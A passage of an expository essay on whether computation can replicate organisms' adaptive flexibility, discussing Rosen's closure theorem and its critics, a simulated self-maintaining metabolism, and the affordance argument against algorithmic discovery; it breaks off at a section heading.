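# Can computers replicate the adaptive flexibility of living things?

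## What is said to resist computation, and in what sense

Living things cope with unplanned conditions. They change course, heal, learn, and evolve into new species over many generations. Some biologists and philosophers hold that no computer program can reproduce this adaptive flexibility. Others see an organism as a very complicated physical system, which a computer could in principle reproduce as it does the weather or a moon's orbit. The dispute spans theoretical biology and the theory of computation, and much of it depends on what people mean by "reproduce".

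Even a single cell shows the difficulty. In the 1950s, David Rogers of Vanderbilt University filmed a human neutrophil, a white blood cell that attacks bacteria, as it crawled between red blood cells after a *Staphylococcus*. In notes on the film reprinted by Neatorama (2010), Thomas Stossel, a professor of medicine, observed that the cell ignores the red cells and platelets around it and shoves aside the red cells it bumps into. Neutrophils twist and turn as they go, and can move up to 1,000 times faster than most cells in the body, according to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2017). The cell has no brain, and its genes don't specify the route.

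In the weakest sense, a computer might replicate the chase by predicting it. A program trained on thousands of such films could forecast where the cell will be ten seconds from now, even if nothing in the program resembled a cell. Simulating the mechanism takes more. The program has to represent the receptors on the cell's surface, the protein skeleton that pushes the membrane forward and the chemicals that attract the cell, and calculate how each changes from moment to moment. These calculations produce the chase, and a biologist can use the model to find out what a neutrophil would do with half its receptors missing. Full replication would require a robot or an artificial cell that hunts real bacteria in real blood.

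One argument is that a simulation, however good, is not the thing it simulates. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, a paper on consciousness, point out that a model that correctly forecasts a storm is not a storm. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wrote in *Artificial Life* that virtual organisms are "no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot". This seems right about heat and about digesting a bacterium, but less obviously right about steering. A program that plays chess against a simulated opponent really does play chess, and a program that steers a simulated cell could steer a real device by the same rules if it had sensors and a motor. Harnad's comparison therefore bears more on whether software could be alive than on whether it could be flexible.

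### Three claims about computers and life

*The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) lists four conditions a procedure must meet for logicians to call it an algorithm. It must consist of finitely many exact instructions, give its result after finitely many steps, be something a person could in principle carry out with paper and pencil, and require no insight or ingenuity. In 1936 Alan Turing made this informal idea exact by imagining a machine that moves along a tape one square at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. A function is Turing-computable if some such machine gives its value for every input. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and then does what that machine would do. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, within the limits of their time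 and memory.

Most functions on whole numbers are not computable, because there are too many of them to put in a numbered list, whereas all possible programs can be listed that way. The standard example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem. No Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. "Uncomputable" is therefore a much stronger claim than "slow" or "hard to predict".

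The strongest claim about organisms is that no algorithm could, even in principle, produce the neutrophil's full range of behaviour, however good the model or the hardware. A weaker claim, about practice, is that a suitable algorithm exists, but nobody has the measurements, the equations or the computer time, and perhaps nobody will for a long while. A third claim, about research, is that finding out how neutrophils work is harder to automate than work on information, because somebody or something has to keep cells alive, handle them and wait for them.

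Evidence against one of these claims can leave the others unaffected. A faithful simulation of a neutrophil would refute the claim of practice for that cell and greatly weaken the claim of principle. It would do little to weaken the claim about research, since its builders would have taken their data from slow experiments on living blood. A robot laboratory that ran those experiments unaided would weaken the claim about research but do little to the other two, because a robot can experiment on a cell without simulating it. A failed simulation supports the claim of practice but shows very little about principle. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, found artificial life in this position, with no convincing example of a living system in software and no hard argument that there could not be one. They thought researchers in the field lacked an understanding of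 what makes a system alive more than they lacked computing power.

The same confusion arises over successes. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) conclude that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not refute the claim of principle. They argue that its structures still do not match laboratory ones perfectly, and that it could not have produced them without a large stock of experimental results. But weather models are also imperfect and depend on measurements, and few people infer that the weather is uncomputable. A behaviour that models could not reproduce however much they improved would better support the claim.

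Part of the trouble is that writers who call life "non-computable" do not all mean the same thing. Rubin and colleagues distinguish three meanings:

- No algorithm can generate the organism's behaviour.
- No finite system of axioms captures everything true of the organism. This is compatible with simulating it: arithmetic resists complete axiomatisation too, and computers do arithmetic.
- A program might predict the organism successfully and still leave its autonomy, or what things mean to it, unexplained.

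Only the claim that no algorithm generates the behaviour amounts to saying that computers cannot replicate it in principle. Rubin and colleagues use "non-computable" in a way that does not imply that simulation is impossible, so a reader could accept their thesis and still expect a simulated neutrophil to catch a simulated bacterium.

### Adaptation and self-production

Living things adapt over several timescales. Within seconds or hours, an organism adjusts its physiology: a neutrophil changes direction, and a bacterium that has used up its glucose starts making the enzymes it needs to digest lactose. Over a lifetime, an organism may learn, so that the same stimulus later gets a different response. Learning does not always require a nervous system. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which chemical pathways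 showed six types of learning. Over generations, a lineage evolves as mutations alter its DNA and selection keeps the variants that do better.

Slower forms of adaptation seem harder for a computer to replicate. Physiological adjustment resembles a fixed rule with many branches, and learning resembles a change of settings within the rule. Evolution changes the rules themselves, the parts they apply to, and sometimes how further change can happen. A program can change its own rules, because a universal machine stores the program on the same tape as its data and can overwrite it. It is much less clear whether a program can keep producing new kinds of thing or can only rearrange what its author put in.

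Critics of computation put most weight on self-production, which has to continue as an organism changes. A living cell makes the parts that make it. Enzymes, proteins that speed up particular reactions, drive the chemistry that yields the cell's materials, including those for new enzymes and for the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes together in conditions where they work, and controls what comes in and goes out. If either fails, the other soon fails too. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) uses the term organisational closure for this pattern, in which each process arises from at least one other process in the system and helps to generate at least one other. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had earlier coined the word autopoiesis, or self-production, for a system that makes its own parts and boundary. The mathematical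 biologist Robert Rosen's stricter version, "closure to efficient causation", requires that whatever does the producing in an organism be produced inside it.

A cell with closure still needs a constant flow of food and energy. Closure also requires more than persistence. A candle flame and a hurricane hold their shape while matter passes through them, but neither manufactures the components that keep it going. A computer doesn't make its own chips either, and a program that simulates metabolism does nothing to keep the computer powered. Jaeger and colleagues infer from this that an organism has a goal of its own, staying alive, while an algorithm gets its purposes from outside. That may well be true, but it doesn't by itself show that an external purpose limits what an algorithm can do.

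Immanuel Kant expressed the idea in 1790, before the current vocabulary for it existed. He described an organism as a self-organising whole whose parts exist by means of and for the sake of one another. In a watch, by contrast, he wrote that one wheel moves another but does not produce it, and that a watch neither replaces its own missing parts nor makes other watches.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began designing a machine that could build a copy of itself. The machine is a pattern in a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that all change state at the same moment, each following the same rule based on the states of its neighbours. Part of the pattern is a long tape of coded instructions, and the rest reads the tape and extends an arm that writes new squares. The machine uses the tape twice. It follows the instructions to build a new body, then copies the tape and attaches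 the copy so that the offspring can also reproduce. Cells use DNA in much the same way, and von Neumann devised the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

The automaton first ran successfully only in 1994. Agüera y Arcas recounts in *Is Life a Form of Computation?* that its body took up 6,329 squares and its tape another 145,315, and that one act of reproduction needed 63 billion steps. For decades, then, nobody could compute the automaton in practice, although it was computable in principle.

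Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, concludes from work of this kind that life literally is computation and DNA literally is a program. Von Neumann's automaton supports the narrower claim that the logic of reproduction needs nothing beyond an algorithm. The automaton doesn't have to obtain building materials, because to "build" on the grid is to change the state of a square that is already there, and no part needs fuel or wears out. Rubin and colleagues report Rosen's objection that von Neumann had conflated a universal computer with a universal constructor. The first formal model of autopoiesis, which drew on von Neumann's automata, had a similar gap, because its designers supplied the essential catalysts from outside.

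### The argument from computable physics

The general argument for computability starts from physics. An organism consists only of physical parts, and what those parts and their surroundings do determines what the organism does. A computer can calculate what the parts and surroundings do to any accuracy needed, so it can calculate what the organism does, including how it adapts. Nobody has to foresee the adaptations, which emerge from the calculation just as the chase emerges from the receptors and the skeleton.

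The premise about accuracy is the controversial one within physics. It does not follow from the Church-Turing thesis, the widely accepted view that a Turing machine can carry out any effective procedure, because that thesis concerns what a person can calculate by rote. It needs a separate claim, named the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram, that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Church-Turing thesis treats the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis as an open question. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can lead from computable starting conditions to behaviour that violates it. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible.

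Randomness is another possible obstacle to computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) explains that if one recorded, every second for ever, whether any atom in a radioactive sample had decayed, then with probability one no Turing machine could print the resulting string of digits. If chance events of that kind matter inside cells, no program will retrace the exact path of a particular neutrophil. But a program that draws random numbers could still generate chases like those of neutrophils, and that would seem to be enough for adaptive flexibility.

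These doubts come from mathematics and physics, and none of them is specific to living things. A cell's machinery also works amid constant thermal jostling, so it is hard to see how anything the cell does could depend on the hundredth decimal place of some quantity. A few critics nevertheless reject the premise about physics directly. The best known, Roger Penrose, looks for uncomputable processes in the brain.

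Rosen, and later Jaeger and colleagues, reject the argument's step from parts to whole. On their view, an organism breaks no physical law and a program can approximate aspects of it, but no formal description fully captures a system whose parts produce one another, so a simulation will always miss some of its behaviour and some of its capacity to evolve. Jaeger and colleagues accept that, if they are right, organisms are a counterexample to the view that all physical processes are computable. If the molecules follow computable laws and the cell does not, then a simulation that is accurate about every molecule must be wrong about the cell somewhere, and the critics need to explain where. They answer that every program begins from a fixed set of variables and rules, and that organisms are not confined to one. The argument from affordances, the opportunities that surroundings offer to a particular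 organism, has the same basis, because its premise is that no one could list those opportunities in advance.

Other critics accept that the physics can be computed but deny that anyone could obtain the equations or starting measurements for such a complex system. Unless they can show that this obstacle is permanent, their claim is about what is possible in practice. Harnad objects only to the inference that a correct simulation of a living thing would itself be alive, not to the calculation.

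Abramsky and colleagues take a middle position. They think present formal tools handle self-reference and self-modification badly, and they want better ones, including self-modifying algorithms and genetic programming, in which programs evolve by variation and selection. Both run on ordinary computers, so the criticism seems to apply more to today's models than to computation itself. Abramsky and colleagues also explain Rosen's remark that "life is not an algorithm" by saying that a Turing machine delivers a fixed, timeless result, whereas a living process has no final result and keeps generating new structures. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because Turing's computable numbers include π, and a machine that computes π prints digits without end.

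## Rosen's proof that an organism is not a machine

Robert Rosen thought he could prove that organisms differ from machines in principle. He had studied under the biophysicist Nicolas Rashevsky, whose motto was to throw away the physics and keep the organisation. So Rosen ignored what a cell's parts are made of and asked only which parts produce which others. In 1958 he published a minimal diagram of a cell in these terms, called the metabolism-repair system or (M,R) system. His book *Life Itself* (1991) gives his full argument that nothing organised this way is a machine.

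### How the regress of causes ends

The diagram starts with metabolism. A cell takes in nutrients, A, and its enzymes, f, turn them into products, B. Rosen wrote this as a function: B = f(A). Enzymes wear out, so something has to make new ones from the products of metabolism. Rosen called it Φ, and wrote f = Φ(B). But Φ wears out as well, so the cell also needs β, which makes Φ. Rosen took f as the input for this step: Φ = β(f). In a cell the letters stand roughly for the following:

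- A is the food and other raw material that comes in from outside.
- B is everything that metabolism makes from A.
- f is the set of enzymes that do the making.
- Φ is the machinery that produces new enzymes. Rosen sometimes called it "genetic", and in a modern cell it would include the genes and the apparatus that reads them.
- β is whatever produces new copies of that machinery.

"Repair" is a slightly misleading word, because Φ makes new enzymes and does not mend damaged ones. Many later writers say "replacement" instead.

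The list seems to need another entry for whatever makes β, then another for whatever makes that, and so on without end. Rosen stopped the regress by having B perform the function of β. The enzymes make the products, the products make the replacement machinery, and the replacement machinery makes the enzymes. Everything that makes something is then also made by the system.

Rosen gave a mathematical account of how a metabolic product could act as a rule for making Φ. Each candidate for Φ would turn a given product, b, into some set of enzymes. If no two candidates turn b into the same set, then b and the enzymes together identify Φ. In that case b fixes a rule that leads from f back to Φ, and β is such a rule. Siekmann (2017), in *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity*, objects that this construction adds nothing, since one could choose any rule that leads from f to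 Φ and label it with b. He concludes that closure does not follow from the mathematics and that biologists should treat it as a hypothesis to test. This seems right. The hypothesis is also plausible, since cells do make the proteins that read their genes.

Rosen described the finished loop in Aristotle's terms. The nutrients are the material cause of the products, and the enzymes that transform them are the efficient cause. Because the loop makes its own enzymes, it is closed to efficient causation, and Rosen held that a material system is an organism exactly when it has this property. His diagram of a Turing machine lacks it because nothing in the diagram makes the hardware f that turns input A into output B.

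### From the loop to the theorem

Rosen used "model" in an unusual sense, to mean a set of quantities that someone could measure on a system, each to a certain precision. Adding a quantity or measuring an existing one more precisely gives a larger model. He called a system a mechanism if a computer can simulate all its models, and he counted every machine, including every Turing machine, as a mechanism. He also held that every mechanism has a largest model, which contains everything knowable about it, and that a mechanism is the sum of its parts, in the sense that one can describe each part separately and join the descriptions without losing anything.

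The proof assumes that a closed system is a mechanism and derives a contradiction. *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (Chu and Ho, 2006) reconstructs it in detail. It draws the loop a little differently, with f making Φ directly, so f both turns nutrients into products and makes the replacement machinery. In a mechanism, Rosen thought, each of these jobs must belong to a separate part, so f has to split in two. Something must now make each half of f, so Φ has to split as well. But then the half of f that makes Φ has two things to make, so either it splits again or one part of Φ has no maker. The splitting never ends, and the regress returns. Rosen concluded that f cannot split, that a closed system has no largest model, and that an organism is therefore not a mechanism.

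Rosen's followers interpret this more carefully than the many readers who take it to mean that nobody can simulate an organism. Gatherer and Galpin (2013), in *Rosen’s (M,R) system in process algebra*, explain that these followers, who call themselves relational biologists, distinguish simulations from models. A simulation only has to behave like the organism, while a model has to have the same pattern of causes. Siekmann illustrates the difference with two of Turing's papers. A computer that passed Turing's imitation game would simulate a human speaker, however it produced its sentences. Turing's later theory of how an embryo forms patterns is a model because it traces the patterns to two chemicals that react and spread at different speeds.

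On this careful reading, the theorem would show only that a program can't count as a model in Rosen's strict sense, however well it matches the organism. This wouldn't establish the stronger claim, which Rubin and colleagues also attribute to Rosen, that no algorithm can generate an organism's behaviour.

Bishop and Nasuto's recent argument against computational theories of mind has the same limit. They argue that physical facts alone do not determine which computation a device performs, because somebody has to decide what counts as a state and where the device ends. They hold that consciousness depends on physical organisation grounded in metabolism rather than on abstract computation, though they allow that an artefact could be conscious. If they are right, a program might adapt as well as any animal without being conscious.

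### The exchange between Chu, Ho and Louie

In 2006, Chu and Ho objected to Rosen's premise that each function in a machine belongs to its own part. They imagine two identical grids of squares, each a cellular automaton. A simple machine runs in the left grid while the right one stays blank, so some square on the left must help carry out the machine's function. If the machine runs in the right grid instead and the left one stays blank, that same square still has a state but no longer contributes to any function. Whether a part performs a function therefore depends on the rest of the system, even in an ordinary machine. If machines don't meet Rosen's condition either, an organism's failure to meet it doesn't show that it isn't a machine.

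Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie declared this argument "null and void". Chu and Ho (2007) list his objections and answer them in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines*. Louie held that Rosen had proved his theorem mathematically, so no example could contradict it. But a sound counterexample would show that the proof contained a mistake. Besides, Chu and Ho had examined the simplest machine in Rosen's own book rather than offering a counterexample. Louie also complained that they had defined a mechanism as any system that is the sum of its parts, whereas Rosen claimed only that mechanisms have this property. They replied that their argument never assumes that every system with this property is a mechanism. Louie also objected that they had drawn the closed loop wrongly, but their argument does not depend on the drawing, which they say matches one in *Life Itself*.

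Louie's more important point is that Rosen never said artificial life is impossible, only that life is noncomputable. Chu and Ho accept this distinction for artificial life made from chemicals, but they think the two statements are equivalent for artificial life made from software.

In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, also from 2007, Chu and Ho put the objection into mathematical form. They prove that for any finite system with more than three states, analysing it into separate measurements is not simply the reverse of assembling it from separate parts. For example, suit and rank together identify every card in a pack, but nobody can divide the pack into two piles so that only the suit varies in one and only the rank in the other. This result contradicts Rosen's proof, which requires the two operations to match in every mechanism.

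Chu and Ho also doubt that there is a largest model. Suppose a grid of squares is running a Turing machine, and someone has a complete scheme for recording the state of every square. The same scheme fits an identical grid whose squares are in random states and which runs nothing. The scheme therefore can't contain the information that the first grid is a Turing machine, although Rosen's largest model should contain everything knowable. They conclude that the theorem might still be true but is "unproven".

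Rubin and colleagues call the attempted refutations inconclusive and agree with Louie that critics replace Rosen's careful definitions with looser ones. But Chu and Ho had to supply their own definitions because Rosen only hinted at a mathematical definition of his two central kinds of model. A defender can reasonably ask for a better reconstruction, but until someone provides one, it is hard to treat the theorem as established.

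### Solving the equations

In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart solved Rosen's equations more directly, using the lambda calculus. This is a notation for computation in which everything is a function and any function can take any function, including itself, as input. It can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Abramsky and colleagues point out that the lambda calculus suits Rosen's system well, because f makes B, which is itself a function that makes Φ.

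With β = B, one can substitute the equations into each other until only f is left:

f = f(A)(f)(f(A))

Reading from the left, f(A) is B, B applied to f gives Φ, and Φ applied to B gives f again. The lambda calculus has a standard tool for such equations, which seem viciously circular because the unknown appears on both sides. This tool, a fixed-point operator, treats the right-hand side as a function of the unknown and returns something that the function leaves unchanged. Mossio and his colleagues used it to find f, B and Φ.

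The equations also have a solution that can be checked by hand. If f is the function that returns itself for every input, then B, Φ and β all equal f, and every equation holds. A programmer can write this function in one line, and every call to it finishes at once, but it is clearly not an organism. Circular definitions evidently don't prevent computation, and we learn very little about life from Rosen's equations unless we restrict what the letters can stand for. Abramsky and colleagues themselves see a large gap between mathematical sketches of this kind and plausible biological mechanisms.

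María Luz Cárdenas and colleagues objected in 2010 that the lambda-calculus version by Mossio and his colleagues treats product and catalyst as one thing. According to Gatherer and Galpin's account of the dispute, B stands for all the products of metabolism, and only some of them act as catalysts. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't look like a barrier to computing. John Prideaux later ran a version on circuit-simulation software that kept the two separate and used a number to set how much of one became the other. Louie replied that this was merely a simulation.

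### A small metabolism that maintains itself

Cárdenas and one of her co-authors, Athel Cornish-Bowden, also helped to build perhaps the clearest example of a closed system on a computer. Piedrafita, Montero and colleagues (2010), in *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System*, start with three raw materials, S, T and U, which the surroundings supply at constant concentrations. The system has three interlocking cycles:

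- The catalyst STU joins S and T to make ST. This is the metabolism.
- The catalyst SU joins ST and U to make STU, which replaces STU as it decays.
- STU also joins S and U to make SU, which replaces the replacement catalyst.

In each cycle the catalyst binds one ingredient, then the other, and is released unchanged when the product leaves. STU, SU and ST all break down at a steady rate, and no catalyst comes from outside. Most simulations of metabolism don't include the production of their catalysts. A model of how thale cress handles the amino acid aspartate, for instance, takes the enzymes as given.

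Piedrafita and colleagues wrote an ordinary differential equation for the concentration of each substance, including the intermediate combinations of catalyst and ingredient. Each reaction runs at a rate proportional to the concentrations of its reactants. They then used a computer to calculate how the concentrations changed from various starting points.

When the catalysts decayed too fast, the system always collapsed. With slower decay it had two stable states. In one, only the raw materials are present and nothing happens. In the other, the system keeps running and replaces its catalysts as fast as they break down. There is also an unstable steady state between the two, and a small disturbance moves the system from there to one of the stable states. The outcome depends on how much catalyst is present at the start. At one decay rate, 0.135 units of STU were enough to start the system, while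 at a faster rate it needed 11.46. Neither ST nor SU could start it alone, but the two together could, because they react with each other.

Once running, the system could recover from large disturbances. When Piedrafita and colleagues removed every form of STU at once, the remaining substances rebuilt it and returned to the same state. Raising the concentration of ST a hundredfold made no lasting difference either. But if faster decay caused a collapse, slowing the decay again did not restart the system unless traces of catalyst appeared. The system therefore had two stable states, although the researchers had designed it only to maintain itself.

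Gatherer and Galpin simulated Rosen's own diagram in a programming language for biochemical reactions, treating molecules as individuals that react by chance. With some settings, the averaged equations predicted that the system would keep going, but it died out halfway through a run with individual molecules. This probably happened because two kinds of catalyst can run out at the same time when only a few molecules of each remain. Gatherer and Galpin reran the STU system in the same way and found that it too might die out early, but would probably continue indefinitely once it had enough molecules.

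The STU system meets Rosen's definition as stated in words, because the system itself makes every component that makes anything. It has no membrane, but Rosen gave boundaries almost no attention. It doesn't follow his equations exactly. In his equations, a metabolic product takes the place of β and turns f into Φ, whereas in this system STU, which plays the part of f, makes SU from raw materials. Piedrafita and colleagues admit that they oversimplify parts of Rosen's analysis. They leave the argument about computability to another paper, saying only that they see no obvious reason why a computer should not simulate such a system.

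The departure from the equations may strengthen the example. STU has two jobs, like f in the reconstruction of Rosen's proof, and the proof requires that no part of a mechanism can have two. In the simulation, STU takes part in both reactions, and nothing has to split. Gatherer and Galpin anticipate a defender's reply that Rosen's systems have no states, while every simulation steps through a sequence of them, and they regard the issue as unresolved. But this objection would apply to a simulation of any system, closed or not, so it can't show that computers fail to capture closure in particular.

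### Whether a simulation has to halt

The most recent defence of Rosen, by Rubin and colleagues, depends on the definition of "computable". They accept that Mossio and his colleagues used a widely accepted notion of computability, but they say Rosen required every computation to finish after finitely many steps. They argue that closure is uncomputable under that requirement. A supervisor would have to check that none of a system's causal loops hangs forever to establish that the system had achieved closure, and they hold that checking this for an arbitrary self-referring network amounts to solving the halting problem. By their own account, Rosen's claim is true if, and only if, computability is defined by algorithms that halt.

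Gatherer and Galpin had already noted that this is not the standard definition, which allows a program to run forever on inputs for which the function has no value. They thought that relying on a private definition would severely weaken Rosen's case. Even if one accepts Rosen's definition, a simulation of a metabolism can run indefinitely, as a computer's operating system can. If a halting computation is required, the program can calculate the concentrations after a million steps, or any other number, and then stop. Halting computations can therefore supply as much of the simulated system's history as anyone asks for.

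The halting problem also leaves people free to run any given program. It rules out only a general test of whether programs halt, and people can still prove that particular programs do or don't. Abramsky and colleagues give the example of a stream defined as a, then b, then the same stream again. The definition refers to itself, yet a computer that follows it will print a, b, a, b for as long as it has power. A program can run without a supervisor who knows in advance how it will end, just as a cell carries on without one until it dies.

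The step from closure to the halting problem also has a gap. To prove a question undecidable, one has to show that an answer to it would settle the halting problem for every program. Rubin and colleagues argue in the other direction, by restating the question about closure as a question about halting, which can be done even with easy questions. One can check that every catalyst in a finite list of reactions is also a product by going through the list once. Predicting whether the system will survive is harder, but Piedrafita and colleagues did so for their system with a routine stability test. There may be no general method for predicting the fate of every self-producing network, but there is none for computer programs either, so this would not distinguish organisms from software.

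Rubin and colleagues call their conclusions provisional. They think the more fundamental problem is that the lambda-calculus equations do not represent Rosen's scheme accurately. Even if they are right, a poor translation of the scheme into a program is not evidence that no good one exists.

Some of the STU system's intermediates contain the same components in a different order and behave differently, which Piedrafita and colleagues take as a hint of how a metabolism might begin to store information. But the system can't acquire new molecules or new uses for old ones, as living lineages do, because the researchers fixed its list of substances and reactions before the program started. Closure alone doesn't show that a program could never do this, and proponents of the argument from affordances, who cite Rosen in support, try to show it by other means.

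## Whether an algorithm can find a new use for an object

In 1966 the psychologist James Gibson proposed the idea of an affordance, something the surroundings offer an organism for good or ill. A step affords climbing, and a locked door keeps people out. Affordances depend on the organism as well as the object, since a step that a person climbs without thinking is a cliff to a beetle. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) argues that organisms keep finding new affordances and that no algorithm can.

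Their main example is an engine block. Its makers intend it to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, its cylinder bores can hold wine bottles, and a person can crack a coconut on one of its corners. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
2. Nobody can deduce one use of an object from another.
3. An algorithm works by deduction, within categories that somebody fixed before it started.
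4. An algorithm therefore can't find a use that its categories don't already contain.
5. Organisms do find such uses.
6. Organisms therefore do some things that no algorithm can do.

Roli and colleagues claim that the number of uses an object has is indefinite, not that it is infinite. What counts as a use depends on someone's goals and abilities and on what else is available, and all of these change. Someone with a leaking ceiling may wrap a cork in a wax-soaked rag, push it into the hole and tape it in place, and no catalogue of the uses of corks would have included that. Different uses also depend on different properties. A paperweight only has to be heavy, so you can't infer anything about an engine block's corners from the fact that it makes a good paperweight.

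Roli and colleagues conclude that, in principle, "not all organismic behaviors are Turing-computable". They count programs that never halt as algorithms, so they don't need the unusual definition of computability that Rubin and colleagues based their defence of Rosen on. Roli and colleagues also apply their argument to evolution in software.

### A robot with a coconut

Roli and colleagues test their argument on an imaginary robot whose goal is to open coconuts. Throwing them at a wall doesn't work, and the only tool available is an engine block, which the robot has been using as a paperweight. The robot has sensors, can move about at random and can learn from what happens. It may bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. It may also push the block to the left or tip it over. The robot has no information showing that hardness will help it open coconuts and that moving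 the block to the left won't.

The task is harder if it takes several steps. Many learning programs improve by making small changes and keeping those that raise their score. But if no single step brings the coconut visibly closer to opening, the score stays at zero until the robot succeeds, so the robot can't tell whether it is making progress. Roli and colleagues conclude that the robot could succeed only by luck, unless somebody had already programmed in the relevant knowledge, in which case it wouldn't have discovered anything.

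If each step offers a hundred options and only the complete sequence gives any sign of success, a robot that tries them blindly may need a million attempts for a task of three steps and ten billion for a task of five. But an animal faces the same options. Roli and colleagues cite New Caledonian crows, which solve problems that need several steps with tools. A crow presumably narrows the options using evolved tendencies and what it has learned about hard and sharp things. We still credit the crow with a discovery, so general knowledge about hardness shouldn't disqualify the robot, as long as nobody told it about coconuts and engine blocks.

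Roli and colleagues think that even bacteria must be able to find new uses for objects to a limited extent, because their evolution depends on it. But a bacterial lineage often acquires a new ability through a random mutation that happens to help, and this also takes blind luck over an unknown length of time. If such luck counts as discovery in bacteria, it is hard to see why it doesn't count in a robot.

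### Uses that nobody named

Roli and colleagues concede that a planning program could deduce that an engine block can crack coconuts if it had three things: a list of the block's properties that included rigid, sharp corners; a rule that breakable things can be broken by hitting them against such corners; and the fact that coconuts are breakable. None of these refers to using an engine block on a coconut. So the program can derive the block's uses as a paperweight and a nutcracker from its properties, without having a list of uses or deducing one use from the other. Similarly, a chess program doesn't need a list of winning positions to recognise a checkmate that nobody has seen before.

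A program can find a new use for an object without being given the concept of a tool, a corner or a breakable thing. Engineers simulate car crashes by dividing each object into thousands of small elements, each with a position, a mass, a stiffness and a breaking strength, and calculating the forces between them. Suppose a program represents a coconut and a block in this way and has the goal of getting the shell into at least two pieces. It tries out positions and speeds, most of which fail, until it drives the coconut against a corner of the block. The force is concentrated on a small area, so the stress there exceeds the strength of the shell and the shell splits.

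In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated players to play hide-and-seek in a world of walls, movable boxes and ramps. The players earned points only for staying hidden or finding the others. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Later the seekers began to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. The researchers had not known that their simulated world allowed this.

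Roli and colleagues say that an algorithm can't find anything that wasn't "at least implicitly" in its original categories, so they could reply that riding on boxes was implicit in the simulator's rules. That is true, but it would be true of anything a program ever found. The coconut trick was also implicit in the hardness and shape of the engine block before anyone thought of it. Either both organisms and programs can find something new or neither can, depending on whether finding an implicit possibility counts. Roli and colleagues would need some further reason to treat the two cases differently.

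Their comparison with LEGO is meant to supply one. A program, they say, is like a world of LEGO bricks, with a huge number of possible combinations but fixed ways of joining. With sticky tape and a cutter, people can cut the bricks into any shape and join them anywhere, so nobody can list all the parts. This shows that a description in terms of whole bricks is too coarse. A model of plastic and glue could represent a brick cut in half without any new categories. Even a detailed model leaves things out. A program that calculates only mechanical forces, for example, would never show that an engine block conducts electricity. But to prove that every program has such a gap, one would have to prove that no computable description is detailed enough for everything organisms exploit. That is the disputed premise about physics again, and the engine block example gives no new reason to reject it.

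### Large worlds and the problem of relevance

Jaeger has since put more weight on the kind of world an organism lives in. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a chessboard, all the information is explicit and every problem is well defined. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and an organism has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. Jaeger holds that an algorithm always exists in a small world, made up of its instructions, computing environment and data, and that it can't step outside its model because nothing outside the model exists for it.

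This is plausible for a chess program but less so for a robot, whose sensors respond to whatever is in the room, including objects its programmers never thought of. The camera's signal has a fixed format, but that doesn't limit what the signal can be about. An eye also sends the brain signals of a fixed kind.

Jaeger and colleagues call the missing ability relevance realisation. An organism's surroundings have an indefinite number of features, and it has to pick out the few that matter. In their example, a paramecium and a porpoise both live in water, but water behaves like syrup at the scale of the single-celled paramecium, which has to drill through it. The porpoise is barely affected by the water's viscosity and has to deal with its flow instead. What matters also depends on the organism's goals. In their view, an algorithm has no goals of its own, so the problem of relevance never arises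 for it.

Jaeger and colleagues liken the way organisms solve the problem to natural selection. Strategies compete, and the organism keeps checking which one is bringing it closer to its goal and switches when necessary. Many programs switch between strategies in this way. Jaeger and colleagues argue that the whole process is not algorithmic, because goals, actions and affordances (what the surroundings offer) shape one another in a circle, so none of them comes first. But Rosen's equations were circular too, and they were solved using the lambda calculus. A program can also update its goals, actions and estimates of affordances in turn, each in light of the others.

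Jaeger's more recent statements are more cautious in one respect. In a July 2026 interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, he discusses his paper *The Cyborg Myth*, which argues against the idea that engineers could replace a brain's neurons one by one with artificial devices and leave the mind unchanged. He objects that nobody can list everything a neuron contributes, because its contribution depends on context and history, and it may do things that nobody expects. He calls this an argument about the incompleteness of models, and says it is an empirical question when such a replacement would fail. He also accepts that people might one day build a device with judgement of its own, though he expects its design to differ radically from present computers.

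"Every model leaves something out" is a much weaker claim than "some behaviour is beyond every algorithm". The first is true of models of bridges and weather as well as models of neurons. Roli and colleagues say that one can always extend a model to cover a behaviour it missed, and that this process never ends. They compare it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed how to take any consistent system of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic and simple enough for a computer to list, and construct a true statement about numbers that the system can't prove. The comparison is only an analogy, because nobody has shown how to take any program and identify something that an organism does and the program can't.

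### Memory, surprise and goals

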